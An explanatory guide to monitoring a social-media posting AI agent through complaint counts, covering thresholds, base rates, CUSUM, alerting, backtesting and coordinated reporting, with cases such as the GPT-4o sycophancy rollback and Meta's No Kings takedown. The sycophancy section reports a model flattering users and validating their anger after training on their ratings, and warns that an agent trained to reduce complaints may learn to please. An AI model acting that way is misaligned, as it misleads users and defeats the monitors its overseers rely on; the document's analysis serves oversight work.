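An operator can separate the two kinds of objection mainly by timing and by comparing posts. Suppose the bus company announces that an AI agent will run its account, and 400 people block it that day, before the agent has posted anything. Those blocks must be about the announcement. Over the following month the account loses about five people a day, whether it posts about timetables or fares. That loss probably reflects a steady dislike of AI and belongs in the baseline. If 60 people then block the account in the hour after one reply, that reply needs attention.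 Comparing the agent with accounts run by people would be misleading, because the dislike of AI would make the agent look faulty even when its posts were good.

Shared blocklists can make the timing of blocks misleading. If one list maintainer reacts to the reply by adding the account, thousands of subscribers might block it at once, even though many of them never saw the reply. Where list membership is public, the operator can count each list as one objection and count individual blocks separately.

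### Harm that the audience likes

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later. Users had rated the update well in testing, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how user feedback contributed to the problem.

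ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably pushed the model further towards pleasing users.

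The same kind of feedback then failed to expose the fault. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the service. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the user results looked good.

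The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

User feedback did help OpenAI find the problem after the release, though OpenAI doesn't say how much came from thumbs ratings and how much from complaints in users' own words. The earlier test probably missed the problem because each person rated the answer in front of them, and flattery is pleasant. The harm is easier to see from outside the conversation, or some time later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

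The episode suggests that it is a mistake to use the same complaints both to train a posting agent and to monitor it. An agent that learns to minimise objections may become more accurate, or it may tell its followers what they want to hear, and complaints fall in both cases. Keeping some signals out of training preserves an independent check, but only a partial one, because readers who enjoy flattery or a false rumour won't produce any of the signals in the table.

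OpenAI said it would rely less on the ratings, add tests for sycophancy, and block releases over concerns about behaviour even when user tests looked good. An operator can do something similar on a small scale by reading a random sample of the agent's posts each week, regardless of how readers reacted to them. This could also reveal mistakes that readers could not have noticed, such as an invented statistic.

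### Why counts need dividing by views

The monitor divides objections by views because a raw count mostly reflects the size of the audience. Bluesky users, for example, sent 54% more reports in 2025 than in 2024, but the number of users grew about as fast, and reports per thousand monthly users fell by about half between January and December. Bluesky attributes part of the fall to an early backlog, when people may have repeatedly reported the same content while it waited for review.

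Dividing by views makes sense only if everyone who objects has viewed the post, which isn't true for Attie. Thousands of people could block an account that had only a handful of views, pushing the rate above 100%. Blocks from shared lists should be divided by something else, such as the number of accounts subscribed to the list, or reported as a raw count.

Dividing by views also gives every view equal weight, so a post that reaches a new audience can raise the rate. Suppose the bus company's followers object to 1 in 10,000 of the posts they see, and strangers to 12 in 10,000. Followers normally supply 90% of the views, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 per 10,000, close to the account's usual 2. One day a popular account shares a harmless notice about a rainbow-painted bus, and strangers supply 90% of the views. The rate rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 10.9 per 10,000, which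 exceeds the company's threshold of 10 and stops the agent, although neither group has become more likely to object.

A new audience can also hide a real problem. If the agent announces the wrong diversion and 20 of the 1,000 passengers who see it object, the rate is 200 per 10,000. If the notice then reaches 99,000 people in other cities, who have no reason to care where the bus stops, the rate falls to 2 per 10,000 and looks normal, even though passengers are still waiting at the wrong stop.

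Both distortions shrink if the operator calculates separate rates for followers and strangers, or for local and distant readers, and sets a baseline for each. This requires the platform to break down its view counts, and smaller groups produce noisier rates. Without a breakdown, the operator could monitor the raw count alongside the rate, because 20 corrections to a bus notice are worth checking regardless of how many people saw it.

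Monitors also underestimate the objection rate of fast-spreading posts, because people view a post before they object to it. If total views double every hour and each objection arrives an hour after the view that caused it, the monitor divides objections from the first half of the audience by views from all of it. The measured rate is then half what it should be, at the time when a delay in pausing exposes the most people. Dividing current objections by the view count from an hour earlier corrects this, provided the operator has measured how long its readers usually take to complain.

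## Setting the threshold for a spike

A useful threshold lies above the ordinary variation in complaints and below the number that a real incident brings. Health agencies face the same problem when they try to distinguish an outbreak from an ordinary rise in cases, and many of the methods come from them. *Detecting Online Firestorms in Social Media* (Drasch, Huber and colleagues, 2015) adapted disease-surveillance statistics to detect sudden waves of angry posts about a company, and tested the method on a wave directed at Coca-Cola. Operators of AI systems still lack settled thresholds, and *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that practitioners continue to complain about false alerts.

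The calculations below use one hypothetical account. A supermarket chain has an AI agent that posts offers and answers shoppers, and a link under each post lets readers report a problem directly to the chain. The chain normally receives 4 reports an hour. Twice a year the agent posts something seriously wrong, and reports rise to 20 an hour. A program checks the count at the end of every hour. Views hardly change from hour to hour, so the program can use the count in place of the complaint rate.

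### Ordinary variation

Even when nothing is wrong, some hours bring 2 reports and others 7. The Poisson distribution describes this variation if reports arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate. With an average of 4, the probability of exactly k reports in an hour is:

P(k) = e^(−4) × 4^k / k!

In a normal hour, the probability of 12 or more reports is about 0.0009. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so a threshold of 12 produces about 8 false alarms a year. During an incident, when the average is 20 reports an hour, the count reaches 12 in about 98% of hours.

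A threshold of 10 would catch 99.5% of incident hours but produce about 71 false alarms a year. The supermarket would get 63 more false alarms a year, while its detection rate would rise by less than two percentage points.

### When reports come in clusters

Complaints are rarely independent. One shopper's angry reply encourages others, or a newsletter sends a thousand people to the same post. The average may still be 4 an hour, but the hourly counts are overdispersed, meaning that their variance is larger than the Poisson model allows. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* describes the same pattern in many disease-surveillance systems.

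The negative binomial distribution can describe these counts. It treats the underlying rate as something that itself varies from hour to hour, and a second number, the size, sets how much:

variance = mean + mean² / size

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so it would be 4 here. Suppose the supermarket's logs show a variance of 12 instead. The size is then 2, because 4 + 16/2 = 12. For this particular mean and size, the probability of reaching a threshold n is:

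P(n or more) = (2/3)^n × (1 + n/3)

With n = 12 this is 0.0385, or about 338 false alarms a year. The average number of reports hasn't changed, but the account now has a false alarm almost every day instead of one every six or seven weeks.

An operator can check for clustering by dividing the variance of its ordinary hourly counts by their mean. A result near 1 supports the Poisson model. The supermarket's result is 3, so a threshold set from the average alone would have produced about 40 times as many false alarms as expected.

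### How many alarms are real

Incidents are rare, so even a small false-alarm probability can produce more false alarms than real ones. If each incident counts as one hour, a threshold of 12 catches about 1.96 of the two incidents a year. If reports are independent, it also produces 8 false alarms a year, so about 20% of alarms are real. If reports are clustered, there are about 340 alarms a year, and only about 0.6% are real.

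| Threshold | False alarms a year, independent reports | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms a year, clustered reports | Share of alarms that are real | Incident hours caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71 | 3% | 658 | 0.3% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 8 | 20% | 338 | 0.6% | 98% |
| 14 | 0.7 | 74% | 170 | 1% | 93% |
| 16 | 0.04 | 98% | 84 | 2% | 84% |
| 22 | Almost none | Almost all | 10 | 7% | 36% |

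The last column assumes that reports arrive independently during an incident. If they arrive in clusters of 2, as they do at other times, a threshold of 12 catches only about 67% of incident hours.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same calculation for software that detects computer break-ins. His hypothetical site produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intruders. Even if the software flagged all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would make about 98% false. Studies he cited from power stations and factories suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though he noted that nobody had yet run such experiments in computer security.

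Published accuracy figures can hide how many of a detector's warnings would be false when hostility is rare. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (Shala, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that read Reddit threads as they grew and warned when hostility was building. It caught 59 of 60 hostile threads after an average of fewer than nine comments, and wrongly flagged 13 of 60 calm ones. So 82% of its warnings were right, but half the test threads were hostile, a much higher share than most accounts see. If only 1 thread in 100 were hostile and both error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the warnings would be right.

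Even those error rates may be too low. Of the 100 calm threads in the full collection, 85 came from science communities, and none of the hostile ones did, so the model may have been responding partly to subject or style.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Whether 20% is good enough depends on the harm a needless pause does (C) and the harm a justified pause prevents (H). C can include unanswered shoppers and a lost afternoon of offers. H excludes harm from whatever readers saw before the pause, since pausing can't undo it.

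If the probability of a real incident is p, pausing prevents an expected harm of p × H and wastes an expected (1 − p) × C. Pausing is the better choice when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to:

p > C / (C + H)

If the supermarket judges that H is 20 times C, the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At a threshold of 12, 20% of alarms are real when reports are independent, so the system should pause the account. When reports are clustered, only 0.6% of alarms are real, so the system should not pause it.

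H and C are hard to estimate, but rough estimates are often enough. At a threshold of 12, pausing is worthwhile for the first version of the account if H is more than about 4 times C, and for the clustered version if H is more than about 170 times C. An operator who knows only that the ratio is between 10 and 50 would therefore pause in the first version and not in the clustered one.

The 20% is also an average over all alarms, and a count of 12 is much weaker evidence of an incident than a count of 19. The odds of an incident at a given count are the ordinary odds, 2 to 8,758, multiplied by how many times more likely that count is during an incident than in a normal hour. If reports are independent, a count of exactly 12 is about 27 times more likely during an incident, but the chance that one is under way is still only 0.6%. The chance is 3% at 13, 14% at 14 and 44% at 15. Since the cut-off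 is 4.8%, the supermarket should pause at 14 rather than 12.

Never pausing costs the supermarket 40C a year, because there are two incidents at 20C each. The combined annual cost of needless pauses and missed incidents is 71C for a threshold of 10, about 9C for 12 and 3.3C for 14. The supermarket would therefore be better off with no automatic pause than with a threshold of 10. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* uses a similar approach, choosing the alarm point that minimises expected cost.

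For the clustered account, the best threshold is 22, with an annual cost of about 35.5C, only slightly better than never pausing. The operator would gain more from reducing the clustering than from adjusting the threshold any further. For example, the operator could count several complaints from one thread as a single objection.

### How long to count

A shorter counting window can stop an incident earlier, but it counts fewer reports. The table gives the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms at about 8 a year or fewer, assuming that reports are independent and that the incident starts at the beginning of a window.

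| Window | Threshold | False alarms a year | Caught in the first window | Caught within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 3 | 24% | 66% |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 4 | 67% | 89% |
| 60 minutes | 12 | 8 | 98% | 98% |

The half-hour window stops two-thirds of incidents 30 minutes sooner, but it misses more of them in the first hour. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for an agent that posts constantly. Real incidents also don't start on the hour. If one starts at half past, the expected count at the next hourly check is 2 + 10 = 12 reports, with only a 54% chance of reaching the threshold.

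Recalculating the last 60 minutes continuously would avoid this problem, but the count would reach the threshold by chance more often. It reaches 12 whenever a report arrives and the previous hour already contains 11. With 35,040 reports in a normal year and a 0.19% chance of exactly 11 in the previous hour, that happens about 67 times a year, compared with 8 for hourly checks. Some of these crossings would come in quick succession, and the operator could treat them as one alarm, but a threshold calculated for hourly checks is still too low for continuous ones.

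Long windows also keep alerts firing after a problem has ended. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who keep online services running, describes an alert based on a 36-hour average that goes on firing for 36 hours after an outage ends. Google recommends firing the alert only when a second, shorter window is also over the threshold, and suggests making that window a twelfth as long. For the supermarket this would be five minutes, and fewer than two reports would arrive in that time even during an incident. Fifteen minutes is more realistic, and would still help prevent a second pause over a post that staff have already deleted.

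Another option is to wait for confirmation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting policies because acting on every signal is expensive when real intruders are rare. If the supermarket paused only after at least 10 reports in each of two consecutive hours, it would have about 0.6 false alarms a year and catch 99% of incidents that lasted both hours. But the agent would keep posting through the second hour, and the reduction in false alarms would be smaller if busy hours tend to follow one another.

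Google advises against alert rules that require a problem to persist continuously, because any brief recovery restarts the timer. In its example, a service fails completely for five minutes in every ten but never triggers an alert that requires ten continuous minutes of failure.

### Small accounts

In its first month, the supermarket's account had a fortieth of its present audience. It received 0.1 reports an hour on average, and an incident would have brought 0.5. A threshold of 1 report an hour would have produced false alarms at a rate of more than 800 a year. A threshold of 3 would have cut that rate to between one and two a year but caught only 1.4% of incident hours.

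Complaint rates, such as the ratio of replies to likes, are unreliable at small counts. Google gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure produces a 10% error rate and alerts an engineer immediately. The usual remedy is a minimum count, such as ignoring the rate until at least five people have objected. This prevents needless pauses but leaves the account unprotected until the fifth objection.

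More elaborate statistics can need even more data. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested five methods for detecting changes in incoming data, using census records that had not changed. A popular method, the population stability index, compares the shapes of two histograms. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days of the test with 50 records a day, and on fewer than two days with 200. An operator who applied it to a few dozen replies a day would probably get frequent false alarms too.

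Google suggests combining small services that are likely to fail together. An operator can do this with accounts that share a model and instructions, because a faulty update would affect all of them. Forty accounts the size of the new one would receive 4 reports an hour together, enough for the hourly threshold to work. A mistake on one account would still be hard to detect in the total, so someone has to read a sample of each account's posts.

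### Nights, weekends and holidays

People complain more when they are awake. In *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*, Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020) studied 21 waves of outrage on Twitter, measuring activity over the previous 12 hours every half hour. Even over those long windows, activity rose and fell with day and night. They could still see the start of the outrage clearly in the number of mentions of the most-mentioned user, but they warn that good news can cause the same jump.

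Suppose the supermarket's average of 4 reports an hour is made up of 6 an hour during a 12-hour day and 2 an hour during a 12-hour night. If reports are otherwise independent, a fixed threshold of 12 gives about 88 false alarms a year, nearly all in the daytime, instead of the 8 it would give at a constant rate. The threshold is also too high at night, when an incident that multiplies the rate by five brings an average of 10 reports an hour and the count reaches 12 only 30% of the time.

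Separate thresholds of 15 by day and 9 by night reduce false alarms to about 7 a year and raise the chance of catching a night-time incident in its first hour to 67%. The day-night difference alone would raise the variance from 4 to 8, so some apparent clustering may come from using a baseline that ignores the time of day.

Baselines for a few broad blocks of the week, such as weekday mornings and weekend nights, are steadier than a separate baseline for each of the 168 hours. Eight weeks of records provide only eight counts for each hour, so an average of 4 has a standard error of about 0.7. Public holidays and planned events, such as a price rise, need separate treatment.

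### Watching several signals

An operator has good reason to watch more than one signal, because nobody knows which signals the next incident will affect. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that a monitor detects a change quickly when the chosen measure matches that change, and may hardly work when it doesn't.

Each extra signal adds false alarms. If the supermarket watches five independent signals that all behave like reports, and pauses when any of them reaches 12, it will have about 40 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm probability by the number of signals. To keep the total to no more than 8 false alarms a year, the supermarket must raise the threshold for each signal to 14. The total then falls to about 3 a year, but a signal that responds to an incident catches 93% of incident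 hours instead of 98%.

Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms in his tests and often reduced detection too, but his detailed results show the same number of false alarms with and without it at every sample size. The arithmetic is better evidence for this trade-off than his experiment. The correction is also stricter than necessary for signals that rise and fall together, as blocks and hostile replies often do.

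False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of accounts grows. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* examined false alarms for 959 diseases. The rarest diseases had the lowest false-alarm rates but produced the most false alarms in total, because there were so many rare diseases. Similarly, if a company has hundreds of small accounts, they could cause most of its needless pauses even if each account rarely triggers one.

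### Slow rises

A check that counts reports one hour at a time doesn't take earlier hours into account. If an agent's answers gradually get worse and reports double to 8 an hour, the count reaches the threshold of 12 in only 11% of hours, so the first alarm comes after about nine hours on average.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from hour to hour. The program keeps a score S, and after each new count x it calculates:

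new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

The allowance k lies between the normal rate and the rate worth detecting. For Poisson counts, the standard choice is the difference between the two rates divided by the natural logarithm of their ratio. Here k is (8 − 4) / ln 2 ≈ 5.8, rounded to 6. Counts in ordinary hours are mostly below 6, so they lower the score towards zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a limit h, here 10.

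| Hour | Reports | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 + 8 − 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 + 9 − 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 + 7 − 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 + 10 − 6 | 10, alarm |

None of the four counts would have reached 12.

Scores in successive hours depend on each other, so multiplying a single-hour probability by 8,760 doesn't give the number of false alarms in a year. Statisticians instead use the average run length, the average number of checks before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short when something is. Software can calculate it from h, k and the report rate by tracking how the score moves between its possible values. Quantargo's *arlCusum* (2021) documents this for one free package.

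For independent reports at the normal rate of 4, this CUSUM has an average run length of about 8,000 hours, or one false alarm every eleven months. When the rate doubles to 8, the average run length falls to about 5.6 hours. The hourly threshold of 12 gives a false alarm about every 1,100 hours and takes nine hours to detect the doubling. Raising the threshold to 14 would make false alarms slightly less frequent than the CUSUM's, but detecting the doubling would then take 29 hours. Clustered reports would shorten the CUSUM's run length too, so the clustered account would need a higher limit or a version built for negative binomial counts.

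CUSUM is less useful for sudden jumps. At 20 reports an hour, a CUSUM score that starts from zero reaches 10 within the first hour 84% of the time, while the simple threshold is crossed 98% of the time. Disease data show a similar pattern. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compared methods in Western Australia at similar false-alarm rates. The best of the simpler rules caught 40% of outbreaks on the first day and no more in the rest of the first week. A negative binomial CUSUM with a 28-day baseline caught 27% on the first day but 60% within the week.

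*Lean back and wait for the alarm?* tested six detection methods on past hospital outbreaks. A negative binomial CUSUM flagged the start of five of seven sporadic outbreaks, while the other five methods flagged all seven. The sample is small, but the result supports using a CUSUM alongside an hourly threshold rather than in place of one.

### A lower threshold for alerts

An alert costs much less than a pause, so it can go out on weaker evidence. Suppose having someone read an alert and look at the posts costs the supermarket 0.05C. A person responds more slowly than an automatic pause, so suppose an alert prevents only half the harm, or 10C. The same cost rule then gives a cut-off for sending an alert of 0.05 / (0.05 + 10), or about 0.5%.

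If reports are independent, a count of 11 means a 0.1% chance of an incident and a count of 12 means a 0.6% chance. The supermarket should therefore send an alert at 12 and pause the account at 14. It can expect about 8 false alarms a year, and fewer than one a year will pause the account. The CUSUM should also send alerts, because a slow rise usually leaves time for someone to look.

The clustered account needs thresholds of 16 and 22. With these, it would have about 84 false alarms a year, including 10 needless pauses, and the automatic pause would catch only 36% of incident hours. The people reading the alerts would then have to provide most of the protection.

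Other fields also use several thresholds. Google recommends calling an engineer immediately when a service uses 2% of its monthly error allowance in an hour, and filing a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes three thresholds for a CrowdStrike tool that detects intruders searching a company's directory of users and computers. The low threshold catches as many malicious searches as possible while keeping false alarms below an average of 1 a day per customer, and the medium threshold does the same with a limit of 0.5. The high threshold minimizes false alarms while catching at least 30% of malicious searches.

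A daily limit is easier to choose than C and H because it is based on how many alerts the staff can read. The limit can't show whether those alerts are worth reading, so it is better suited to triggering alerts than to pausing posting.

### Testing the thresholds on past data

Before letting the program pause anything, the operator can run it on old records to see when it would have paused posting. Someone first has to mark the real incidents, preferably by reading the posts without seeing the complaint counts. Otherwise, they will tend to mark the hours with many complaints as incidents, and the test will never count unreported harmful posts as misses.

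A replay of past data to test a threshold should use only data that was available at the time of each decision. A report that arrived at 3 PM can't count toward a decision at 2 PM, even if it concerns a post from the morning. The replay should measure false alarms per year, the share of incidents caught, and how long each took to detect. If staff stopped the agent during a past incident, later counts will be lower than they would have been, which can make a threshold that takes longer to trip look worse than it is.

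Thresholds should also be tested on data that wasn't used to choose them. Shala and colleagues tried 125 combinations of three thresholds on 80 threads, then tested the best combination on the other 120. Their scoring formula weighted catching hostile threads twice as heavily as avoiding false alarms, because they considered a missed escalation worse than a false alarm. Two of the three chosen thresholds were the lowest values they tried, so a lower setting might have scored better. For an account, the natural split is by date, with thresholds chosen on the earlier months and tested on the later ones.

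Past data are much better at revealing false alarms than at measuring detection. At 338 false alarms a year, the clustered account would produce about 13 in a fortnight, while the independent one would probably produce none. Running the program for two weeks with its pause disconnected would therefore show whether the model is wrong. Incidents are too rare to measure detection this way. Even if the program catches both of last year's incidents, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 22%, because a program with that rate would catch both about 5% of the time.

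Simulated incidents can partly make up for the shortage. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* used simulated outbreaks to compare 21 detection methods. The supermarket could add about 16 reports to randomly chosen ordinary hours and count how often the program reacts. It should also simulate gradual rises and night-time incidents, because a simulation tests only the kinds of incident its designer imagined.

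Occasional simulated spikes are also useful once the system is live. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) reports that when alerts were few or dull, reviewers couldn't tell a calm day from a badly set threshold. If the system missed a simulated spike, that would show the threshold was badly set.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to the system. For a posting agent, those changes include a new model, new instructions and a sudden gain in followers. If the supermarket's audience doubled, 8 reports an hour would be normal, and the pause threshold of 14 would stop the agent about 300 times a year, even if the reports were independent of one another.

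## False alarms and coordinated reporting

A count above the threshold shows that complaints are unusually frequent, but not why. The table sorts false alarms by five possible causes, with examples from the hypothetical bus company and supermarket.

| Cause | Example | What helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden larger audience | A popular account shares a harmless bus notice with strangers | Views jump, while the objection rate within each group of readers stays level |
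| A divisive but accurate post | The agent announces a fare rise | Readers object to the decision, and the post matches the official fares |
| A news event | After food poisoning at a rival chain, shoppers report every post about chicken | Old posts and similar accounts get more complaints too |
| A measurement fault | The platform's view counter stalls | The raw number of objections hasn't changed |
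| An organised campaign | Members of a forum that dislikes plant-based food report a post about vegan sausages | Reports arrive within minutes of each other, in similar words, often from people who never follow the account |

Measurement faults are the easiest to rule out. Suppose the bus company's agent gets 4 objections from 20,000 views, its usual rate of 2 per 10,000. If the counter stalls and shows only 500 views, the calculated rate is 80 per 10,000, eight times the level that stops the agent. The program could ignore the rate whenever views drop suddenly, but the account would have no protection until the counter recovered.

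Pauses related to news events are harder to classify. If the supermarket's agent publishes a scheduled joke about umbrellas on the day of a fatal flood, the post contains no error, but most managers would still want the agent to stop. The operator should decide in advance whether bad timing counts as a fault. Otherwise its false-alarm figures will depend on who reviews each case.

A post can have a real problem even when the reports about it are coordinated. For example, an allergy charity might ask its members to report a recipe that the agent has wrongly labelled nut-free. Their reports would be correct, even though they would arrive together and use similar words. Signs of coordination are a good reason to rely less on the number of reports, but someone still has to look at the post.

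### Meta's takedown of the No Kings account

On 17 October 2026, Meta's automated systems took down the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, an alliance of hundreds of organisations opposed to Donald Trump's administration. Meta said a spike in the account's own activity triggered the takedown. It did not mention complaints in either of its public explanations.

The No Kings Coalition was holding nearly 3,000 events that day to encourage early voting in the US midterm elections. In a letter to Meta, the coalition wrote that its Instagram account disappeared at around 1:30 PM Eastern time and became visible again at 3:03 PM, but that its administrators couldn't get back in until 5:41 PM (No Kings Coalition, 2026). The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension* gives the time they got back in as 5:33 PM. Either way, the coalition could not post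 for about four hours, and the public could see the account for more than half of that time.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave two explanations. In one, written that evening and quoted in TheWrap's *No Kings Instagram Account Disappears Amid Nationwide Trump Protests*, he said accounts can trigger automated systems when they "post, share or comment at very high frequencies". The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours.

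The next day Stone wrote that the spike was "primarily in the account's 'reading' behavior". Meta's security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. The requests looked like bot traffic, so the automated protections took the account offline. The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* quotes this statement at length, then gives the coalition's reply, which is about posting and so doesn't contradict Stone's explanation.

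The second explanation is more plausible. The coalition's social media team later said it had used Claude to search for keywords and hashtags, according to UA.News' *No Kings says Meta does not plan to change policy*, which summarises an Ars Technica report. Stone didn't say which Claude tool was involved or who was running it, and the fourfold figure comes only from Meta.

The timing made many people suspect political pressure. Ars Technica found no evidence that the administration had asked for the takedown or that Meta employees had acted for political reasons. Meta also said a similar mistake had shut down a Republican account on Facebook, according to Dagens PS's *Meta pressas efter avstängt konto inför valet*.

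The spike was in reading rather than complaints, so the episode can't show how often complaints wrongly stop an account, but it illustrates the risk of acting on a spike before anyone has looked for its cause. A team following a national day of action has an obvious reason to read four times as many posts as usual. IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* likewise describes how demonstrations produce surges of posts and comments that can resemble coordinated manipulation.

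The event that caused the spike also made the needless pause unusually harmful. Under the supermarket's cost rule, pausing is normally worthwhile when the chance of a real incident is above 4.8%. On a day when a needless pause does 20 times its usual harm, that threshold rises to 50%. The spike is also weaker evidence of a real incident on such a day, because it has an innocent explanation. An operator can set higher pause thresholds in advance for elections, product launches and other known dates.

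Stone said an automated re-review found the mistake and restored the account about an hour later, although the coalition's times suggest it took closer to 90 minutes. If the re-review relied on information that Meta already had at 1:30 PM, running it first would have prevented the takedown.

The Oversight Board (2026), a body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It also questioned why the account wasn't in cross-check, a programme under which designated accounts can get human review before Meta acts against them. Fourteen state attorneys general asked whether human reviewers had been involved.

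Legum (2026) pointed out in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* that Stone's two explanations differ. Meta may have needed a day to find out which activity had set off its system. An automatic pausing system should record the signal that triggered each pause, the count and the baseline, so that the reviewer knows what to investigate first.

### Campaigns against notes and accounts

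Coordinated reporting is a deliberate attempt to cause the kind of spike that triggers an automatic pause. One documented example involves Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers on X write and rate. X shows a note under a post only after raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

In March 2025, an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a claim about drug use by the former First Lady Jacqueline Kennedy. Volunteers proposed a note refuting it, and the note earned "helpful" status about three hours later. The account's owner then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful. About a day later, the note lost that status, according to *Get Noted* (2025), a report in CJR by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre. The Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals from Shadow of Ezra and a second channel.

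The timing suggests that the appeal worked but doesn't prove it. The Tow Center doesn't report how many subscribers rated the note, and other raters might have changed the result without them. It also gives the outcome for only one note, so the success rate of the other appeals is unknown.

Meta has disclosed similar campaigns against people's accounts. In December 2021 it said it had removed a network in Vietnam whose members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of false complaints against activists and government critics. In April 2022 it said it had removed about 200 accounts run from Russia that had falsely reported people, most of them in Ukraine and Russia. Meta said both networks were trying to get people removed from its platform. The announcements are good evidence that such networks exist, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed.

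Targets of coordinated reporting can rarely measure it themselves. In BuzzFeed News' *Meme Creators Want Instagram To Change Its Content Moderation Policies*, an Instagram creator blamed mass reporting by hostile men for the removal or suppression of women's posts. She may have been right, but people outside the platform can't easily tell a removal caused by a reporting campaign from one caused by an automatic filter.

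### Defences and their costs

The supermarket pauses its agent at 14 reports an hour, so 30 members of a hostile forum could easily trigger a pause by all reporting an accurate notice about vegan sausages within an hour. Several defences could prevent this, but each would also make some genuine incidents harder to catch.

If the supermarket counted distinct reporters instead of reports, one person could no longer stop the agent by pressing the report link 14 times, although the 30 forum members could still stop it. The supermarket would have to recognise each person, perhaps by asking them to sign in, and some shoppers with real complaints wouldn't bother. A careful shopper who finds errors in six different posts would also count only once.

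The supermarket could give more weight to reporters who have been right before. A simple formula is:

weight = (reports upheld + 1) / (reports made + 2)

A shopper with no history gets a weight of 0.5. Someone with 9 of 10 reports upheld gets 0.83, and someone with none of 10 upheld gets 0.08. If most ordinary reporters are new, the pause threshold of 14 reports becomes a weighted total of 7. The weights of 30 forum members with ten rejected reports each would total only 2.5. But if all 30 were reporting for the first time, their weights would total 15 and pause the agent.

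Weighting is therefore most useful against repeat offenders. It worked well in Ye and Steinhardt's simulation, where the agents could build up a record, but most shoppers probably report only once. Somebody also has to judge the old reports fairly. Platforms rarely act on reports of misinformation, so a platform that based the weights on its own decisions might come to disregard people who were right. The supermarket can avoid this by checking old complaints against its own price lists and labels.

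Another option is to give less weight to reports from accounts that are new, or that seem to belong to the same person or group because they share a device or network address. This makes it harder to run a campaign with freshly created accounts. But it also discounts reports from someone who opens an account to report a dangerous mistake, and may discount those from unrelated customers who share an address on a shop's free Wi-Fi. The operator usually can't identify linked accounts because the platform holds most of the information needed. The discount also does little against real people with established accounts. Meta said the Vietnamese network relied mainly on a mixture of authentic and duplicate accounts, so this defence would have reduced the effect of its reports but not eliminated it.

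Sampling uninvolved viewers avoids relying on people who choose to complain. The supermarket would ask a random sample of people who saw the sausage notice whether anything was wrong with it. Even if all 30 forum members had seen it, they would make up 0.5% of 6,000 viewers, and a sample of 100 would probably include at most one of them.

The answers take time to arrive, though, and if 5% of people respond, the supermarket must ask 2,000 viewers to get 100 answers. A small sample can also miss a serious fault that few readers would notice. If 2% of viewers know enough to spot a mislabelled allergen, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none of them, and if it includes one or two, their objections would be easy to dismiss. Sampling is probably too slow to trigger a pause. It's better suited to deciding whether a disputed kind of post is acceptable in future.

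Requiring agreement across groups is a stricter test. The supermarket could divide readers into those who usually like its posts about plant-based food and those who usually don't, and pause the agent only if objections rise in both groups. The forum then couldn't trigger a pause by itself. The supermarket needs a long record of people's reactions to form the groups, and the rule works badly when a mistake harms only one group. If the agent describes a sausage containing milk as vegan, nearly all the objections will come from people who buy vegan food.

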